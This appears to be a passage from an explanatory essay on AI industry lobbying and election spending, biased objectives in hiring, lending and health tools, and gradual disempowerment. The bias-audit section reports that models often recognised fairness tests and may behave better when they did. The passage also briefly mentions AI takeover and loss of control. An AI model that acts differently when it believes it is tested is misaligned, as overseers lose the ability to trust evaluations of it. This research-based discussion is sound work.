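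Newer AI companies are catching up with older technology companies in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google stayed at around $6.5 million and Microsoft at about $5 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia by the second quarter. Meta still spent the most of any large technology company in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies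 and their trade associations.

Three AI companies spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure that quarter. AI companies could therefore spend many times more on lobbying, with little effect on their budgets, if they thought it would work.

The amounts don't measure how much influence the companies gained. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, so companies had good reason to lobby more whether or not their lobbying succeeded. The companies also disagree with each other, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight.

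### Election money

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on such spending. The total covers donations to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

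Two networks of AI super PACs dominated. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its main donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the source for these details, puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic donated to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not be used on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive personally gave $1 million to the network.

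The AI networks followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent about $170 million in the same elections. In 2024 the main crypto network, Fairshake, claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The table shows the results of some of the most expensive contests in 2026, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

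| Contest | Industry | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | AI | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | AI | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Ohio, Senate | Crypto | $64 million to keep out Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Crypto | Almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |

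Bores had helped write New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. He lost, as Leading the Future wanted, even though the other side spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result probably did little to change policy.

A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor measure of its power. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Such groups put small amounts into safe seats to reward friendly politicians and to look unbeatable. White argues that much of their influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, a network can affect votes in Congress without spending against most members, and defeats like the one in Ohio reduce its influence by making the threat less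 believable.

### Government suppliers and surveillance

Governments increasingly buy AI from the same companies they regulate. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Campaign Legal Center also points to Palantir, which builds custom AI systems for government agencies. A supplier gains leverage if an agency can't work without its software and would need years to replace it. Having four suppliers makes switching easier, which is why Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy critical systems from several independent companies.

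Surveillance is where AI has most clearly reduced a state's need for people. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 full-time staff and a vast number of informers to watch 16 million citizens. A state can now follow people through a city with facial recognition cameras, and read intercepted messages with language models, using far fewer staff.

There is direct evidence from China that this helps rulers. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of protests. Governments bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products for both the state and commercial customers. This is the kind of feedback loop Kilian describes, in which political control and the AI industry strengthen each other.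 But China was already a one-party state, so the study can't show that surveillance technology would turn a democracy into an autocracy.

### The backlash of 2026

American voters pushed back against the AI industry in the 2026 midterms, rejecting AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures covered 10 states, and voters worried about electricity bills, local control and the speed of construction (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Democrats who won in Texas also campaigned on data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). James Talarico, elected to the Senate, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost almost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor, had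 called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

AI super PACs became more cautious even before election day. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

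The losses of the candidates they backed are weaker evidence of a backlash than the ballot measures, in which voters decided on data centres directly. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to opposition to data centres. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the pro-regulation side, which suggests that voters were mainly turning against the party.

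Those votes also show that automation doesn't end companies' dependence on local communities. AI companies need land, electricity and building permits, which communities can often refuse. A company that no longer needs a town's workers may still need its approval for a power line. This gives residents some bargaining power, though the company can look for another town, and banning a data centre doesn't give residents a share of AI's profits.

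Legislatures and courts have constrained the industry too. In 2025 California and New York adopted laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The same year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The settlement was 200 times what the three AI companies spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, but about a seventh of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in that quarter. Courts can make a company pay for past conduct without much reducing its economic power.

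### Rivals and citizens

Rivalry between AI companies also limits the political influence of any one of them. Anthropic backed one political network and OpenAI's president backed an opposing one in the same elections, so lawmakers heard two well-funded views on regulation instead of one. But rivals may still agree on some issues, such as low taxes on AI profits, and their competition doesn't protect voters on those issues.

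Rivalry between countries makes it harder for one ruler to dominate the world, but it also gives governments a reason to automate their armies and stay close to their leading AI companies.

AI can make it easier for citizens to take part in politics. A small group that could not afford lawyers or analysts can now ask a cheap model to explain a 1,000-page bill, search spending records or draft an objection to a planning application. This should help most where a group's main problem is a lack of expertise.

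AI may not reduce the advantage of wealth, however, because political work has depended on time as well as money, and time is spread much more evenly. Suppose 200 volunteers each give five hours a week to a campaign, while a company employs 25 full-time staff to oppose it. Each side has 1,000 hours a week. Now suppose AI agents can do the same work for $1 an hour. If the volunteers can spend $500 a week on them and the company can spend $100,000, the volunteers have 1,500 hours and the company has 101,000.

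## How systems built for biased objectives deepen inequality

Whoever controls an AI system also chooses its objective. A bank can set its lending software to maximise profit, while a charity could use the same software to help as many poor families as possible buy a home. The two would lend to different people, even if they predicted equally well who would repay. An objective is biased if it gives some people's interests more weight than others', or measures those interests wrongly.

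### One number and many interests

In *The Political Economy of AI*, the Oxford economist Kasy (2024) describes AI as building systems that maximise a single measurable objective, such as the number of clicks on an advertisement or the chance of winning a game of chess. People want different things, so almost any decision such a system makes leaves some people better off and others worse off.

When a system decides whom to hire or lend to, it typically maximises the average over all applicants of:

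*h* × (*Y* − *c*)

Here *h* is 1 if the system accepts the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, *Y* is what the applicant is worth to the decision-maker, and *c* is the cost of accepting them. For an employer, *Y* is the worker's contribution to profit and *c* is the wage, so the system hires everyone whose expected contribution exceeds the wage. The formula has no term for what the job is worth to the applicant, so someone who has been out of work for a year gets no more weight than someone with three other offers.

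Kasy judges the effect on society by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a system raises a shareholder's income by $100 and lowers a clerk's by $60. Society gains $40 if the weights are equal, but loses the equivalent of $20 if a dollar counts twice as much for the clerk. Kasy points out that one can also work backwards from a decision to find the weights that would justify it, and that these weights show whose interests had power.

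In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, Kasy said that the main question about AI is who gets to pick the number a system is built to optimize. In the 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs makes that choice, and a few large companies control much of these resources.

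In a review of the book, Autor (2026) considers the objection that firms use the same resources to make countless products, and customers who dislike a product don't have to buy it. Kasy replies by comparing AI to the enclosure of common land in England, which made farming more productive but enriched large landowners at the expense of small farmers. AI companies have similarly trained their models on what millions of people wrote and drew, mostly without paying them. Autor finds the comparison convincing but notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to any concentrated corporate power. A simpler reply for hiring and lending software is that the customer is the employer or the bank, and a rejected applicant can't take their business elsewhere.

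Refusing to share one's data gives little protection, because AI learns patterns from many people at once. In one of Kasy's examples, a health insurer pays patients for their medical data and learns which traits predict a disease. Each patient gains from the payment, but premiums then rise for everyone with those traits, including people who never sold their data.

### Misalignment and conflicts of interest

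Kasy accepts that an AI system can be misaligned with its designers' wishes, because they can't put everything they care about into one number. For example, an employment agency might use software that maximises the share of proposed matches that end in a job. If jobseekers face penalties for refusing an offer, the software may steer them into work below their skills, which raises the agency's success rate but lowers wages. Software that is better at maximising the measured outcome can do more harm to outcomes that nobody measured.

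But Kasy thinks the conflict is more often between the owner of a system and everyone else. A system can then do exactly what its owner wants and still cause harm. Owners have good reason to repair a system that fails to meet their own goals, but no such reason to fix harm they profit from. Better engineering may make that harm worse, because it serves the same goal more efficiently.

In the interview, Kasy also dismissed the idea that AI could escape human control, arguing that a human always picks the number it optimizes. This argument is less convincing. Kasy's own account of unmeasured outcomes suggests that a powerful system could optimize the number someone picked in ways nobody wanted. A biased objective and a loss of control are separate dangers, and one system could pose both.

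Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, adds that the book's focus on predictive AI leaves open questions about systems that generate text or act as agents. Language models fit Kasy's account less well. Their developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. If such a model favours men when it screens job applicants, nobody may have chosen that objective.

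### Ranking for engagement

Kasy's main example of a conflict of interest is a social network that ranks posts to maximise engagement, such as clicks and time spent, because engagement sells advertisements. If the ranking also harms teenagers' mental health or democracy, the company can treat this as collateral damage. Kasy says only that such harm has "arguably" occurred, and experiments on the political effects have given mixed results.

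Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users in 2023 with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said the political posts it chose made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. In a field experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. This changed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

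Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which shows how well the usual ranking serves the company. But their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly, and they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

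An experiment that changes one person's feed doesn't change the feeds of friends, journalists and politicians, so it could miss effects on a whole society. These experiments are good evidence that engagement ranking serves the platform and can spread hostility, but they didn't measure income or wealth, so they can't show whether it makes anyone poorer.

### A hospital tool that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a wrongly measured objective is a tool that American hospitals used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

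The full paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains why. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool did not use race. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, because insurance records contain costs and illness is hard to sum up in one number.

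Spending was a poor measure of need because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty, distance from care, distrust and discrimination by doctors could all contribute. The tool predicted cost with little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

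Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new tools in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each tool ranked highest.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
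| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the new tool still found many of the high-cost patients. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the selection threshold, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real tool could raise the share that much, because it would have to predict the illnesses that the simulation took as given.

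Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer had not intended the bias. It confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. The case is therefore a poor guide to what hospitals use today, but it shows how a reasonable-looking target can carry past inequality into future decisions. It also shows that an owner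 may readily fix a biased objective when the fix costs little.

### Why fairness needs a choice of values

Even with the right target, a tool can be fair by one standard and unfair by another. American courts used a score called COMPAS to predict whether offenders would commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than White people to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. According to a 2018 review by Joshua Loftus and colleagues, a tool generally can't meet both standards unless it makes no mistakes or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

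The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in 2017 with an identity that holds for any tool that labels people high-risk or low-risk:

*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- *v* is the precision, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- *m* is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
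- *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool labels high-risk.

Suppose the tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
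| People wrongly labelled high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A harmless person is more than twice as likely to get the wrong label in group A as in group B. To match group B's false-positive rate in group A at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Unless its predictions are perfect, someone has to decide whether wrongly detaining people is worse than missing dangerous ones, and who should bear the errors.

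The base rates may also be wrong. Courts observe only arrests and convictions, so if the police watch group A more closely, its recorded reoffending rises even if its behaviour is the same. A tool can meet either standard on these records and still preserve that bias.

Kasy's more radical criticism is that many definitions of fairness only require a system to treat people of equal "merit" equally, where merit means value to the decision-maker. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly and approved exactly those who would repay would satisfy these definitions, however many poor families it turned away. Better prediction can make a system fairer in this sense while leaving people's lives more unequal. Kasy would therefore judge systems by their effects on people's welfare. But this requires the weights from the earlier formula, and people disagree about those at least as much as they do about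 fairness.

### How past decisions become training data

A biased system can also produce the data that later systems learn from. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentencing tool that recommends longer prison terms for one group. Long sentences make it harder to find work after release, so more of the group may reoffend, and the next version of the tool will then learn to rate the group as a greater risk. Hiring software that learns from past hiring decisions can reinforce a gap between groups in the same way.

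Bohdal and colleagues model the change in bias over repeated rounds of training as compound interest. If each round multiplies the bias by 1.1, it is 2.6 times as large after ten rounds, whereas a multiplier of 0.9 leaves only about a third of it. They argue that the multiplier is typically above 1, because models have sometimes shown more bias than their training data, but they did not measure it over successive generations of a deployed system.

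A gap can persist, even without growing, because decision-makers don't see how the people they reject would have done. Kasy notes that a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its old records wrongly suggest that people in one district rarely repay, and its software rejects them all. The bank then gets no new data that could correct the mistake. It could find out by lending to some of them at random, but it would bear the cost of any bad loans, and rivals could copy what it learned.

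### What tests of language models have found

Researchers test language models for bias much as economists have long tested employers. They submit two applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex, usually the name, and compare the answers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of Black and White names for each model. The table shows the gap in invitation rates for six of the models.

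| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 points for Black names | None detected |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.2 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

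The 2023 model's bias towards White names was larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among big American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black ones. This suggests that developers' later training can override patterns in the text that models learn from, so the feedback loop is not inevitable. Such training can also overcorrect, which is unfair to a different group.

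*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect of race or sex after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect. The data rule out all but a very small racial penalty in hiring rankings, but they are less precise for lending and medicine. Models may behave better when they recognise a test. When asked about a request to compare identical applications, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but they rarely did so when the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality.

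Small changes to the task can bring a bias back. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-White candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language but penalised them when the advertisement stressed "cultural fit". In a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove these gaps.

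Models favour men more consistently when the question is about money. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both versions. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An earlier comparison, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), also found the clearest bias in advice on salary negotiations and almost none in answers to exam-style questions.

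Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models in a preregistered experiment. All four advised men to ask for more money than equally qualified women. The average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Although the requests contained no information about children or preferences, the models also gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation assistance a higher priority for men.

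If a woman asked for and got $1,594 less, then received 3% raises for 30 years, she would lose about $76,000 in total. But the experiment measured the advice, not what anyone did with it. It also used only names typical of White Americans, so it can't show how race would change the results.

The hospital tool suggests a possible reason for the salary gap. Women earn less on average, so a model that accurately estimates a woman's likely pay may still give her bad advice. Developers may also have worked harder to prevent biased hiring decisions, which are an obvious legal risk, than biased advice. The experiments don't test either explanation.

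In lending, the clearest evidence of bias comes from a test that varied applicants' neighbourhoods instead of their names. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) took real mortgage applications and changed only the minority share of the neighbourhood's residents and, within a narrow margin, its relative income. Three of four small open-weight models denied applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often. The widest gap, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, was 20.6 percentage points. The fourth model, from Mistral, denied both versions about equally often but gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited "other", which an applicant can't easily challenge or fix, in 51% of denials, compared with 8% for the White versions.

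Agarwal and colleagues also tried telling the models to be fair, with inconsistent results. For Llama 3.1 8B, telling it to ignore the neighbourhood cut the average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

These results may exaggerate the bias of real lending systems. The applications contained no credit scores, so the models had little information besides the neighbourhood, and a lender could leave out the minority share. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) supplied credit scores to a model from Google and found the same approval rates for typically Black and White names, although it also reports bias in the model's internal workings.

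Llama 3.1 8B, which had the widest gaps in the mortgage test, also favoured Black names more than any other model did in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. A model can evidently favour a group in one task and penalise it in another, so a good result in hiring is weak evidence of fairness in lending.

The most reassuring recent result comes from medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models cases of patients in pain, varying only the patients' race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main set of models was significant after correction. Pain ratings were almost identical across groups, but the results for opioid prescriptions were less precise. The choice of model mattered far more than race or sex. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model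 and its settings.

### Whether people decide more fairly

A biased system can still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, with little change over time. In 2023, American lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for the most common type of home loan. Agarwal and colleagues report that disparities remain after adjusting for credit scores and income. Among patients with similar pain in one emergency department, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

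Human bias is also harder to examine. Kasy points out that anyone with access to a system can change one fact about an applicant and run it again. This let Gao and colleagues measure each model's bias from 24,024 pairs. A hiring manager cannot forget the first application and judge it again with a different name, so economists have to send thousands of fictitious applications to real employers, and they can rarely show that one manager discriminates. A developer can also retrain a system within weeks, as the hospital tool's manufacturer could by changing the target, whereas discrimination in hiring has hardly changed in decades.

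Outsiders often don't have that access. Obermeyer and colleagues could see a commercial tool's data and predictions, but most researchers have to test such tools from outside, and rejected applicants know even less. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't establish that the software is biased.

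When many employers use such software, it can also repeat the same mistake at each of them, which a single manager can't do. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of unfairly rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same system and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. Using different systems would give the applicant more chances, even if each system was just as biased.

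## When inequality of power could become permanent

An employer that profits from biased hiring software can spend part of the profit on keeping the software legal. If that works, the employer keeps profiting and has more to spend next time. On a larger scale, wealthy people and companies can use their money to influence laws and the objectives of AI systems in ways that make them wealthier. This loop could turn a small inequality of power into a large one, but the inequality would become permanent only if every way of reversing it failed.

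### The loop between wealth, power and rules

Every part of the loop between wealth and political power already exists. AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections and lobbying. A single favourable rule, such as the Texas tax exemption for data centres, can be worth many times what they spend, whether or not the spending secured it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the loop could work with AI. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to oppose laws and attitudes that protect human jobs. As they grow richer, they can spend more on shaping policy and public opinion, and each success makes them richer. The tobacco industry used its money this way for decades.

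A loop can also fade out. Suppose that a 1% rise in owners' wealth relative to everyone else's raises their influence by *a*%, that 1% more influence makes the rules *b*% more favourable to them, and that 1% more favourable rules raise their wealth by *c*%. The gain from going round the loop once is:

*g* = *a* × *b* × *c*

If *g* is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and an initial advantage of *x* levels off at *x* / (1 − *g*). If *g* is 1 or more, the advantage keeps growing. The table shows what happens if AI initially raises the owners' relative wealth by 10%.

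| Gain, *g* | Advantage after one round | After ten rounds | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 12% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 69% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 21% | 185% | No limit |

AI could strengthen each link between wealth and political power. The same money buys more political work when AI agents can do it cheaply. Rulers who depend less on people's work and taxes have less reason to refuse what capital owners want. As capital's share of income grows, those owners gain more from low taxes on capital.

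Other forces weaken the loop. Companies with opposing interests partly cancel out each other's lobbying, and competition between AI developers reduces the profits they could spend on politics. Courts and elections can undo what lobbying has won. Public anger may be especially useful because it can grow along with the inequality. The votes against data centres in 2026 were one sign of such anger.

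Nobody seems to have measured the gain of the whole loop, so it is unclear whether it is above or below 1. It probably differs between countries and changes over time.

### Inequality as a factor in other risks

Even temporary inequality of power could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, though it may not threaten humanity's future by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the fighting, but the war could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

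*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies this idea to AI that already existed or was close to release. It argues that AI changes the balance of power between states, between states and companies, and between states and citizens, as well as how people get information. These changes can increase tension between countries, divert resources and make political decisions worse. Governments then handle nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and more advanced AI less well.

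The relationship between states and companies matters most for economic inequality. In February 2021, Australia proposed a law to make platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before they reached an agreement. Companies with that much leverage might also be able to weaken rules on AI safety.

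Even a small effect of this kind could matter. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century. If lobbying against safety rules raised that chance by a tenth, it would go from 10% to 11%. Even if a later government broke up the companies responsible, people would already have faced the added risk.

The argument depends on each step having a substantial effect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw the steps as a diagram without numbers and call any conclusions about the steps' relative importance "speculative at best". They tentatively rank tension between states as a greater concern than the surveillance of citizens, because tension affects five of their six sources of risk and surveillance affects only one, a stable repressive regime. They largely leave aside the ways AI could help governments respond to danger, so AI could even reduce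 existential risk overall.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to arguments of this form in general because evidence for one step does not support the whole chain. If a chain has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance of happening.

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more direct route from ordinary harms to an existential catastrophe. Most discussions of existential risk from AI involve a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system taking over, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

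The process starts when different AI systems cause limited harm in the economy, politics or the military. These parts of society depend on each other, so harm in one spreads and worsens problems in the others. As the problems build up, society becomes less able to correct them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content and surveillance have destroyed public trust. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

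The scenario is far from present conditions. In the United States, where wealth is unusually concentrated, the top 0.1% held about 15% of household wealth in 2026. Inequality is only one of several causes in the scenario, and it contributes mainly by leaving people poor, angry and unwilling to cooperate when the crisis comes.

The crucial assumption is that society becomes less able to repair damage as the damage mounts. Suppose AI causes ten serious disruptions a year. Institutions can fix 12 a year when they have no backlog, but one fewer for every ten disruptions left unresolved. If a shock leaves 15 unresolved, they can still fix 10.5 a year, so the backlog shrinks. But if a shock pushes the backlog above 20, they can fix fewer than ten a year (9.5 at a backlog of 25), so the backlog grows and reduces their capacity further.

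The main published objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), is that both this account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the harm worse, and treat society as passive. People who see their situation deteriorating may organise, strike or elect a different government. In the example above, this would mean that institutions fix more disruptions when the backlog is larger. If they could fix one more for every ten unresolved, even a backlog of 25 would shrink by 4.5 a year.

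The criticism is a little too strong in Kasirzadeh's case. Her diagram of the process includes temporary recoveries, and she leaves open how to recognise when stabilising feedback can no longer contain the damage. But the unrest in her scenario only deepens the crisis and never leads to reform.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a collapse could spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The accumulative hypothesis therefore explains catastrophe more convincingly than permanent loss.

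### Gradual disempowerment

The account by Kulveit and colleagues needs no collapse at all, and the economy could grow throughout. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on human work and thought.
2. AI replaces much of that work and thought because it is cheaper or better, and anyone who refuses to use it loses out to competitors.
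3. People then have less influence, and AI also becomes better at exploiting incentives that already reward harmful behaviour.
4. The loss of influence spreads. Companies use economic power to change laws, for example, and the new laws increase their economic power.
5. People eventually can't command resources or affect important decisions, and in the worst case they can't keep themselves alive.

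Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while most economic activity serves purposes that have little to do with them. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If someone's income doubled while the price of energy rose fivefold, they could buy 60% less energy than before, even in a booming economy.

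This differs from a small group of people taking power because the owners could lose control too. An investor might let an AI system make every decision because investors who don't are losing money. The investor would still own the fortune but no longer decide how it is used. On this account, extreme inequality between people could be a stage on the way to a world in which hardly anyone has power.

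The argument rests on the same assumption as the intelligence curse, that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues extend this assumption from rulers to culture. Harmful ideologies have so far been limited because a community that destroyed itself could no longer spread its beliefs. If AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers, that limit would disappear. But the argument is much weaker if laws, habits and moral beliefs can keep institutions working for people even when the institutions have no economic need for them.

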